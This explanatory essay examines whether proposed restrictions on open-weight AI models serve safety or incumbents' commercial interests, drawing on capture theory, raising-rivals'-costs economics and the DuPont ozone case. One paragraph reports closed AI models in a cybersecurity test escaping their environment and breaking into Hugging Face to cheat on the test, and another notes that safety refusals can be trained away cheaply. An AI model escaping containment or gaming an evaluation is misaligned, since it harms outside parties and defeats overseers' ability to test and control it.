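# Telling safety from self-interest in the regulation of open-weight AI

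## Open-weight models and the two readings of a restriction

Once trained, an AI model of the kind that runs a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models to itself and sells access to the models, which makes them closed models. Alibaba posts the weights of many of its Qwen models online, where anyone can download, change and run them. Models released this way are called open-weight.

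Officials and legislators in the United States have been considering restrictions on open-weight models. Supporters see these proposals as safety measures, while opponents see them as an attempt by the sellers of closed models to get rid of cheap competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* includes both readings. It reports that the two companies are warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models and stand to gain from the extra scrutiny, and that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say the result could be regulatory capture.

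"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", though companies often use the two interchangeably. In a draft statute, Dean W. Ball, a policy writer who now works for OpenAI, defines an open-weights release as one that makes the parameters available for download, and an open-source release as one that also includes the code and the training data, under a recognised open-source licence. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) treat openness as a spectrum from paid access over the internet, through downloadable weights, to full publication with no limits on use. They note that developers market models as open-source even when the licence restricts commercial use.

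A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Deleting the original page leaves the copies on other people's disks, and their owners can train them further, rename them, build them into products and pass them on. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, contrasts this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which someone can at least find and remove. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending openness from a large group of technology companies, concedes that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

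### The safety argument and the argument for openness

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The seller of a closed model can also watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten safeguards overnight or withdraw the model. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, the trained refusals are the only one of these defences left, and anyone with a copy can train them away. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars of computing for a recent Chinese model with strong hacking abilities. After that, nobody can see what the user does with the model.

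A company can correct a misjudgment about a closed model but not about an open release, which makes all of this worse. Before releasing the weights, it has to be right about everything that strangers may later get the model to do with more training and better tools. In a statement of July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, adds that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. If that is right, the argument can succeed even if misuse is rare, since one case could be enough. But the argument applies only to models with dangerous abilities, and Amodei calls open-weight models without them a public good. It therefore does not support a restriction that also covers weak models.

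The first argument for openness is that it keeps prices low. When anyone may host a model, hosts compete and none can charge much above cost. Customers who run the model on their own machines also keep their data there and do not depend on a supplier who may raise prices or change the product. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Congress that such benefits reach every industry sector (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Researchers need the weights too, because they can modify and study an open model far more freely than a closed one.

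There is also a security case for openness, which an incident from July 2026 illustrates. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts how closed OpenAI models, running a cybersecurity test with their safeguards off, escaped the test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but this required sending them real attack commands, which their safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware. With it, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data outside the company. The signatories of the open letter argue more generally that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders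 cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

But this is a single incident from computer security, where a defender with a good tool can sometimes act as fast as the attacker. Amodei worries that this is not true of biology. Both camps accept that nobody controls a released model. They disagree about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer may well differ between fields and between generations of models.

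### Seven kinds of restriction

"Restriction" covers at least seven things in the American debate: a ban on release, a licence, mandatory testing before release, liability, a bar on government purchase, limits on foreign models, and official warnings without legal force. They burden different people, so a firm can sensibly support one and oppose another.

A ban on release burdens the developers who publish weights and everyone who builds on their models, but not the sellers of closed models. In the summer of 2026, the White House and Congress were weighing proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. A law can also have the effect of a ban without mentioning weights. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down,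 according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Anthropic can do this to Claude, but no developer can do it to a copy on someone else's computer, so such a duty would rule out releasing open weights unless it made an exception for them.

Licensing requires developers to get approval in advance. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime for advanced models, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a nominally voluntary federal framework already amounts to one. Developers of open and closed models both have to apply, but the paperwork is hardest on small firms, and a regulator may attach conditions, such as monitoring users, that only the owner of a closed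 model can meet. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once publicly advocated licensing for powerful models.

Proposals for mandatory testing differ on what happens after a developer submits a model for evaluation. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. According to Biometric Update, a 2025 bill would have barred deployment, including open-source release, unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act is milder and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July 2026 version, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), would have large developers publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit.

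Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models tested, open and closed, and a commentary in Tech Policy Press also proposes the same review for both. Equal rules can still produce unequal results. An evaluator can test a closed model with its safeguards on, but a realistic test of an open model has to assume that someone will remove them, so an open model may fail where an equally capable closed one passes. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on one blueprint for such tests, warns that the requirement has force only if the government's testing centre has enough staff to keep up with every frontier release. A long queue for testing would delay every firm, but one with older products to sell can wait more easily than a newcomer.

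Liability works after the fact, through the courts. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not need to prove a defect. A developer that releases weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from anyone's later use or modified version, for five years. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The burden of liability depends on who can insure against the risk or reduce it. A closed developer can monitor its customers and charge them for the risk, while a developer that gives weights away earns nothing from most users and cannot supervise any of them.

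A procurement ban stops the government from buying a model but leaves private buyers free to do so. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes procurement bans as one of the tools Washington is using against Chinese models.

Broader limits on foreign models reach private buyers too. The most frequently mentioned is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. SiliconANGLE reports that the department considered adding several Chinese AI developers, and that this would have effectively barred American companies from using their models. That effect looks doubtful, because the House Homeland Security Committee describes Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, as already on the list, and Hugging Face still ran Z.ai's model in July. A limit that worked would burden Chinese developers and their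 American users, and help American sellers of both open and closed models. Amodei thinks it would do little about misuse, because the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Government warnings aren't binding, but they can still influence customers' choices. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and accused them of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A bill that advanced in Congress the same month would publicise the risks of Chinese open models and promote American ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

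The law can also favour openness. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties if nobody makes money from them. Qiu and colleagues model such a rule as a game. A developer picks a level of openness ω between 0 and 1, a regulator sets a threshold θ, and a developer with ω below θ pays a penalty p. Raising p or θ can lead a developer to open its model further, but the size of the effect depends on how good the model is to begin with. Without any rule, developers in the game generally prefer to close their models as performance rises, because a strong model earns enough from subscriptions and licences. On that account, openness is a commercial decision, and a firm that favours it also has commercial interests.

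### Incumbents, rents and capture

Four terms from economics and political science recur in the dispute, and one example can explain them all. Three restaurants in a town sell a hot lunch for $12. A food truck arrives and charges $8, so the restaurants cut their price to $9 to keep their customers. The town council then requires anyone who sells hot food to cook under a fixed fire-suppression hood, which the restaurants have and the truck has no room for. The truck leaves, and the restaurants raise their price back to $12.

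The restaurants are the incumbents, firms already established in a market that a rule affects. The extra $3 a meal is a rent, meaning profit above what competition would allow, which they earn because the rule removed a rival. If the owners spent months and a lawyer's fees persuading the council instead of cooking better or cheaper food, that would be rent-seeking. Capture is a larger charge, because it requires showing that the restaurants deliberately acted to turn the town's food rules from the public's interest toward their own, and did so repeatedly rather than in one convenient rule.

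The companies that sell the leading closed models are the obvious incumbents in the dispute over open weights, but not the only ones. Nvidia and Amazon, which signed the open letter, are established sellers of chips and cloud computing, and cheap models that anyone can run are likely to bring them customers. DoorDash also signed, and is one of three companies whose use of Chinese models the House committees investigated.

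### Motive, benefit and justification

The lunch story contains no information about fires, so it can't settle whether the hood rule was a good one. The argument about open weights has the same gap, because people confuse three questions: why a firm supports a rule, whom the rule benefits, and whether the rule is justified. Each needs its own evidence. Evidence of a firm's motive, if there is any, is in its private documents and in what it does when safety and profit conflict. Costs, prices and market shares show who benefits, regardless of anyone's sincerity. Whether the rule is justified depends on how much harm it prevents, what burdens it imposes, and whether a milder rule would work as well.

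Suppose the owner who pushed the council hardest for the hood rule wanted the truck gone and cared nothing about fires. If an inspector then finds that cooking fires in trucks often spread to the crowd outside and that a hood stops them, the rule is justified despite the owner's greed. Now suppose the owner lost a brother in a kitchen fire and wants only to spare other families, but the records show that trucks almost never burn. In that case the rule is a bad one, even though the owner means well. People usually have in mind a greedy motive behind a bad rule or a good motive behind a good one, but all four combinations are possible, so the council can't decide how to vote from the motive alone. Nor can it infer the motive from the restaurants' gain, which is the same $3 in every case.

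Much of the public debate shifts between these questions. Critics observe that closed-model companies would profit and infer that profit is the aim. Amodei grants that a ban on business use of these models would shield American AI companies from competition, but replies that this "has never been my goal". Masnick (2026), a technology writer, answers that the measures Anthropic does support would ban everything that makes open models good. Masnick's claim is about effects, and it could be true even if Amodei is sincere about his motive. None of these three arguments establishes whether the models are dangerous enough to restrict.

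Motive does matter in one respect, because some of the evidence on the third question comes from the companies, which test their own and their rivals' models and choose what to publish. For example, the House committees rely on an unnamed American developer for the finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. A financial interest does not make such a finding false, but it is a good reason for someone without that interest to repeat the test.

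## How a safety rule can profit established firms

The restaurants in the lunch story gained $3 a meal from the hood rule. The story didn't explain why they would want a rule rather than a cheque from the town, or how a few owners could win against everyone who liked an $8 lunch. Economists worked out answers in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly by studying industries such as oil, trucking and banking.

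### Why an industry would want to be regulated

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Many economists at the time assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. People now treat the paper as the origin of capture theory, although Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

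Stigler argued that an industry can want four things from a government: money, barriers to new rivals, rules that weaken substitutes or promote complements, and fixed prices. The drawback of a cash subsidy is that it attracts new firms, which then take a share of it. The American quota on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry as a whole would have done equally well with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to split the cash with every newcomer. A barrier to entry avoids this problem, and regulators could enforce one strictly. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let a single new trunk airline start since 1938.

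Stigler illustrates substitutes and complements with butter. Its producers would like people to buy less margarine, which replaces butter, and more bread, which goes with it. The dispute over open weights has the same structure, because a free model is a substitute for Anthropic's models and a complement to Nvidia's chips.

Stigler tested the theory on trucks, whose weight every American state limited by the early 1930s. Heavy trucks damage roads, so the limits had a public purpose, but railways were also losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Wear on the roads can't explain that difference. Across the country, states allowed heavier trucks where farms owned many trucks and where railways mostly hauled freight over long distances, which made trucks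 less of a threat to the railways. States also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, as a legislator who cared only about roads would have done. The limits seem to have served both the railways and the public. Stigler's other test, on the licensing of occupations, gave results that he called not robust.

### Why a few firms can beat millions of customers

Stigler's explanation of how an industry gets its way comes largely from an earlier book by the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). A favourable law benefits every firm in an industry, including those that did nothing to get it, so each firm has a reason to leave the lobbying to others. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) shows when a member of a group will pay anyway. Let V be the law's value to the whole group, F one member's share of that value, and C the cost of the campaign. If F × V is greater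 than C, that member gains even if it pays for the whole campaign. F can be a third in a group of three, but it is practically zero in a group of millions.

Suppose that each year a rule would earn three AI labs $100 million each and cost 30 million customers $15 each, or $450 million in all. If a campaign for the rule costs $20 million, any one of the labs would pay that to gain $100 million. No customer will spend a day studying the bill to save $15, so the rule may well pass even though customers would lose $150 million more than the labs would gain.

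Real industries are often small enough for this. Olson cites a count of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. But he limited the argument to single industries. They win tariffs and tax loopholes, he argued, while business as a whole, a large group, had failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Stigler and Olson to AI and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. This treats large technology companies as a single interest, but their interests in open weights differ. Nvidia and Amazon are also few and large, so by Olson's reasoning they should defend open models as readily as closed labs attack them. Hobbyists and academics would benefit from that defence without contributing to it. The potential victims of a misused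 model may have the least influence, because everyone faces a tiny risk and nobody knows in advance who will be harmed. Olson's logic therefore gives as much reason to expect too little safety regulation as too much.

### Why the public still gets something

Sam Peltzman, a former student of Stigler's, explained in 1976 why regulated prices are not all monopoly prices, as they would be if industries simply bought their rules. In his model, a politician sets the price that wins the most political support. Higher prices lose support from consumers, who vote, while higher profits gain support from the industry, which votes and also gives money. Near the monopoly price, profit barely changes with price, so a small price cut costs the industry almost nothing and still pleases consumers. The politician keeps cutting until a further cut would lose as much support from the industry as it gains from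 consumers, which happens below the monopoly price.

The same reasoning suggests that a safety rule passed to please an industry will usually contain some real safety, since a politician can often add it easily. So a bill that benefits the public may still have been passed to please an industry.

Peltzman later amended Stigler's account of how regulation begins. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes him as observing that industries often, perhaps mainly, resist the creation of a regulator and then play a prominent part in its work. American industries fought the environmental and workplace safety laws of the 1970s. Rules that an industry did not seek can still favour its largest members. Proving that a drug is safe and effective costs a small firm relatively more than a large one, and many small banks closed under the paperwork of the Dodd-Frank reforms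 of 2010. A rule's burden on small firms is therefore weak evidence that large firms arranged the rule, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter objects to inferring a rule's purpose from its effects at all. On Peltzman's account, the later, more routine decisions in AI regulation are important, such as who writes the test procedures and who sits on the committee that revises them.

### Raising rivals' costs

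A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They consider a dominant firm competing with small rivals, and a measure that raises everyone's costs. The rivals respond by selling less or charging more, which lets the dominant firm charge more too. It profits if, at its existing level of sales, its price rises more than its average cost does.

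How far the price rises depends on the market. Their model implies that, with the dominant firm's output held constant,

Δp = ΔMC / [1 + ε / ((1 − σ)η)]

where Δp is the rise in price and ΔMC the rise in the rivals' cost of supplying one more unit. σ is the dominant firm's market share. ε is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and η the percentage by which rivals expand their output. If σ is 0.5, ε is 1 and η is 2, the price rises by half of the increase in the rivals' cost, so the dominant firm gains as long as its own cost rises by less than that half. If its share is already 90%, the price rises by only a sixth, because the rivals were too small to hold it down much in the first place. A closed lab therefore has most to gain from burdening open models when they are already serious competitors.

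A rule that raises rivals' costs can pay off immediately, even if the rivals stay in business. By contrast, the traditional tactic of selling below cost until a rival gives up means losing money now in the hope of recovering it later. Scheffman and Higgins, in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, add that prompting a government to exclude rivals can be especially cheap.

However, the formula does not fit every safety rule. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concerns variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. A test before release is a fixed cost, the same for ten customers as for ten million. A rival that pays it and stays in the market has no new reason to charge more per customer. Such a cost helps the dominant firm mainly by driving rivals out or discouraging new ones from starting.

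Salop and Scheffman point out that buyers may gain from a measure that raises prices if it also makes them value the product more. Their welfare calculation counts only the gains of buyers and sellers, so it leaves out most of the people an AI safety rule would protect.

The mechanism may also fail to operate. Scheffman's work on the theory began at the Federal Trade Commission, where lawyers suspected the largest American oil companies of squeezing independent petrol sellers by driving up the price of crude oil. The companies' documents contained many worries about the independents and hints about shutting them out. Relying on those documents alone would have led to the wrong conclusion, since the independents' market share was growing, partly because the large companies were selling their surplus to them.

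### An invented example

Suppose a new law requires a $10 million safety test before each release of an AI model. A closed lab has annual revenue of $5 billion, a start-up has $20 million, and a third group gives its model away and has no sales. Each plans one release this year. These figures are invented.

The test costs 0.2% of the closed lab's revenue and half of the start-up's. The third group cannot pay for it from sales and needs a donor, a grant or a parent company with another business. If the start-up and the group both drop out, the closed lab may be able to raise its prices. A 10% rise would bring in another $500 million if every customer stayed, or $490 million after paying for the test. A 0.2% rise would be enough to cover the test.

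Some customers will leave. Suppose the lab spends $2 billion a year on computing to serve its customers, and this cost falls in proportion as they leave. After a 10% price rise, it could lose about 14% of its business before it was worse off than without the law. If it lost 5%, it would still be ahead by roughly $315 million. The result depends much less on the $10 million than on whether rivals leave and what customers do then. If another closed lab keeps its prices low, or if customers can download a foreign model that nobody tested, the lab may be unable to raise prices by 10%, and the law would then be only a small expense.

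A real lab's profits can be quite sensitive to prices. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives the company's projected operating profit for the second quarter of 2026 as $559 million, or about 5% of revenue. If customers and costs stayed the same, raising prices by 10% would roughly triple that profit, and cutting them by 5% would wipe it out. The company therefore has a lot at stake in competition from cheap models, though these figures don't show how any particular rule would affect its prices.

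### Why the form of a rule matters more than its cost

Money could solve the problem for the start-up and the group that gives its model away. A government laboratory could run the test for free, a foundation could pay for it, or 400 companies that use the free model could contribute $25,000 each. Legislators could also exempt small developers, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act does by applying only to large ones. Politicians have reasons to do so, since people at small firms vote too. Under the oil import quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%.

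Instead of a test, a rule could impose a duty to monitor users and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, much like the shutdown duty in the AI Kill Switch Act. This would cost a closed lab almost nothing, but an open developer could not comply even with unlimited money. Salop and Scheffman describe this possibility when they write that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at virtually no cost to the firm behind it. The duty would remove open models from the market, which the $10 million test would not, even though the test appears more burdensome.

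An open model can pass a capability test, which measures what a model can do. If it can't help anyone build a weapon even with its safeguards removed, it passes, and its developer may publish the weights. A dangerous model fails, so whether the test blocks an open release depends on what the model can do.

Someone who cared only about safety might draft the same duty to withdraw as someone who cared only about profit, so the duty itself is not a sign of bad faith. But the drafter can choose how widely it applies. If it covers only models that fail a capability test, harmless open models can keep competing.

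Who has to comply also matters. Many people use open models through a hosting company, which can monitor its customers even though the model's developer cannot. *Kimi K3*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, quotes an Axios report that the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. A large cloud company could perhaps carry that risk, but a small host could not, so such an order might enrich some of the companies that sell access to open models. It would not affect copies that people run privately.

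### Who gains from restriction and who gains from free models

Closed labs have the clearest interest in restriction, because open models compete with what they sell. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, a company outside the AI industry, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" and said that some open models are as good. Interconnects predicts that open models will lower the labs' margins, which would leave them less to spend on the next model and make investors value them less. It still predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will remain among the world's most valuable companies.

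Companies that sell something used together with a model benefit when the model is free. If a business has $100,000 to spend on an AI system and $60,000 goes to the model's owner, $40,000 is left for computing. If the model is free, the business can spend the full $100,000 on computing. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says that Nvidia can offer its own open models cheaply because it mainly wants to sell chips, and that these models could put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Cloud hosts can rent out computers to run models they did not have to develop. Application firms such as DoorDash spend less on the models their products use, and their investors share the gain.

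Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points to Linux, a free operating system that became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. Investment continued, and profits moved to data, distribution and applications. Stout concludes that a ban on open models would mainly protect a few American firms from competition. The comparison is imperfect because programmers could build Linux piece by piece over many years, while developers must spend a very large sum on a leading AI model before anyone can use it. Still, Linux shows how a company can favour free software for entirely commercial reasons.

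Developers of open models have commercial interests too. The Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that by releasing the weights, Moonshot could let other companies run the model on their own machines while it continued to sell access itself. Interconnects notes that such a developer has an incentive to exaggerate how capable its model is, while competitors with closed models have an incentive to exaggerate how dangerous it is.

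Several of the largest companies have interests on both sides. Nvidia gains when businesses run free models on its chips, but closed labs are among its biggest customers, and they buy fewer chips if open competition makes it harder for them to raise money. Microsoft and Amazon host open models and signed the letter defending them, but Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic. OpenAI and Google publish open-weight models while keeping their most capable ones closed, according to Scientific American. A rule that restricted only the most capable open models could leave those two companies' open releases unaffected and remove the closest competitors to their closed ones. Someone worried only about safety would draw the line in roughly the same place, because the most capable models are the most likely to be dangerous.

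## Coalitions of moral and commercial supporters

People can support the same law for different reasons. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes such alliances. Yandle, an economist, wrote it while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In 1976 he had joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, hoping to teach regulators enough economics to stop them choosing needlessly expensive rules. He was surprised to find that many regulators already knew economics and that companies did not always oppose the expensive rules. Some companies feared the council would succeed in getting rid of those rules.

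### What each partner supplies

Laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays gave the theory its name. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to shut for a day. Regulators were content with the laws too, because they were easy to administer.

Yandle returned to the theory 16 years later in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Baptists give politicians a reason for the rule that can be defended in public, and bootleggers give politicians money from the profits they expect the rule to bring. Yandle thinks neither is enough alone. In the lunch story, the Baptist might be a parent whose child was burned beside a food truck. Councillors who would be embarrassed to vote for more expensive lunches can vote for the rule on the parent's behalf, while the restaurants pay for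 the campaign. Baptists also monitor enforcement afterwards, so the bootleggers don't have to.

The partners don't have to cooperate. Adam Smith, an economist who wrote a book on the theory with Yandle, says in Sincere's *'Bootleggers and Baptists'* (2014) that the two groups had aligned interests even if they did not realise it. In the book's four versions of the alliance, as summarised by the John Locke Foundation (2015), bootleggers may borrow the Baptists' language, support Baptist groups, join them in a coalition led by the government, or pursue the same goal separately. So if a safety group and a closed lab support the same bill, that alone is no evidence that they have spoken.

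Because bootleggers want less competition, they care more about a rule's details than about its goal. They liked a ban on legal Sunday sales, but would not have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, because they would have lost customers. Yandle's favourite example from the 1970s is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. A limit on emissions would have let a plant buy cleaner western coal instead, so producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states celebrated the scrubber requirement, as did most environmental groups.

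Yandle therefore looks for clues to commercial influence in the text of a rule, such as requiring a particular technology when requiring a result would be enough, or setting stricter standards for new plants than for old ones. These clues are only suggestive because, as he noted in 1983, regulators also like simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes.

The moral argument for a restriction can change while the commercial interest behind it stays the same. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, tested the theory against her years in government and found that the winning moral arguments can vary dramatically between administrations. A closed lab could present the same restriction to one president as protection against biological weapons and to the next as a way to resist China.

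### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by whether its costs and benefits each fall on a few identifiable groups or on the population at large. This gives four types of politics, which DeLong (1982) describes in *Models of Regulation*. Wilson was not writing about AI, and some of the placements below are debatable.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
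|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: ban on release; broad limits on foreign models | Client politics: licensing; procurement ban |
| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: mandatory testing; liability | Majoritarian politics: official warnings |

A ban on release has organised groups on both sides, because closed labs would gain from it while open developers, hosts and chipmakers would lose. Broad limits on foreign models also have organised groups on both sides, because they would help American developers and hurt companies such as DoorDash. Licensing protects firms that already have a licence. Its costs fall on customers, who each pay a little more, and on start-ups that may not exist yet. A procurement ban helps domestic suppliers at the taxpayer's expense, and the Chinese developers who lose most cannot vote in America.

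Testing and liability rules impose costs on a few large developers to make everyone slightly safer. Wilson called this type of politics entrepreneurial because somebody has to rouse a public whose members each have little at stake. Moral supporters do most of the campaigning in these cases. In client politics, companies have plenty of reason to campaign but need a respectable argument, so moral supporters are especially valuable to them.

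However, these placements depend on beliefs about the danger. If open weights could lead to a catastrophe, a ban benefits everybody and belongs with liability. If the tests catch nothing and only delay newcomers, they belong with licensing. DeLong reports a similar objection by the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what to do with the common case in which nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. Wilson didn't claim the table explained everything, and he thought a single theory of regulatory politics was about as useful as a single theory of disease.

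### Recruiting the moral partner

Commercial supporters of a regulation do not have to wait for suitable moral supporters to appear. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) investigated whether corporate donations affect what nonprofits tell regulators. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before finalising it. The study matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants by large companies' foundations. Its sample contained 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had received such a grant and commented at least once.

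A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company had donated to it in the preceding year. This estimate compares each pair of company and nonprofit with itself at other times, so a permanent similarity of interests cannot explain it. Their comments were also more alike than other comments on the same rule, especially in the year after a donation. When a recent recipient had also commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to the company's comment. The company seems at least to have got more of the agency's attention, although this does not prove that the agency changed the rule.

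The least charitable explanation is that some nonprofits sell their comments. Alternatively, a company may look for nonprofits that already agree with it and pay for them to speak up. Bertrand and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the company would have to time its gifts very precisely. Even under the milder explanation, an agency that doesn't know about the money will mistake a subsidised ally for an independent commenter. Bertrand and colleagues quote a Monsanto executive who wrote, about funding outside advocates for the company's weedkiller, that "the key will be keeping Monsanto in the background".

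Their data cover only gifts from company foundations, because direct gifts are harder to trace. In an earlier paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), four of the five researchers estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is two and a half times what companies gave through their political action committees, the usual legal channel for campaign money.

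In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, openly joined OpenAI in backing a California ballot measure on young people's use of AI. OpenAI reportedly pledged $10 million, but the campaign's outreach to other child-safety groups did not mention the company's role, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that some people in the coalition were blindsided to learn who was funding it. OpenAI had disclosed its sponsorship in a state filing that January, which lists the coalition under a name that includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2026). Other advocates for children's safety turned against the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a letter in March asking OpenAI to withdraw it and argued that the measure's purpose was to protect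 the company from lawsuits and stricter rules.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The ban on chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, is a harder case for anyone who distrusts such alliances. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which had about a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, argued that the science was too uncertain for regulation and promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat.

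Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain how DuPont's interests changed. The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s while European governments did not. American producers lost about 20% of the world market as a result, and had too many factories and poor margins. DuPont had identified substitutes by the late 1970s, but no customer would pay more for them while CFCs were available, so it stopped funding the research. In 1985, British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and stricter American rules began to look inevitable.

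In September 1986 DuPont endorsed worldwide limits on CFCs. Its substitutes would probably sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and only a few large chemical companies could make them. DuPont said fairly frankly that neither the market nor regulation had provided the "needed incentives" for substitutes, and that with those incentives it could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years.

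DuPont cared about the form of the rule, as Yandle would expect. Limits in the United States alone would have repeated the losses of the 1970s. Greenpeace's hostile account, *Du Pont*, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that no crisis demanded "unilateral regulation". DuPont also wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. After American officials assured DuPont that European producers would gain no advantage, it supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required a 50% cut in production by 2000.

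Scientific findings, as well as profit, influenced DuPont. Its scientists had concluded in 1986 that growing production would significantly deplete the ozone layer. In March 1988, within a week of a report that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. A DuPont representative testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already made its commercial choice in 1986. Both accounts can be true, and it is hard to see what evidence could now distinguish between them.

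The limits were justified. Soon after governments signed the protocol, measurements from aircraft linked chlorine to the Antarctic hole. The protocol has since halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), and INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) notes that researchers have documented the ozone layer's recovery. Anyone who rejected the limits in 1986 because DuPont stood to gain would have been wrong, as would anyone who had relied on the company's doubts ten years earlier. The chemistry stayed the same, but DuPont emphasised uncertainty while it depended on CFCs and danger once it was selling substitutes.

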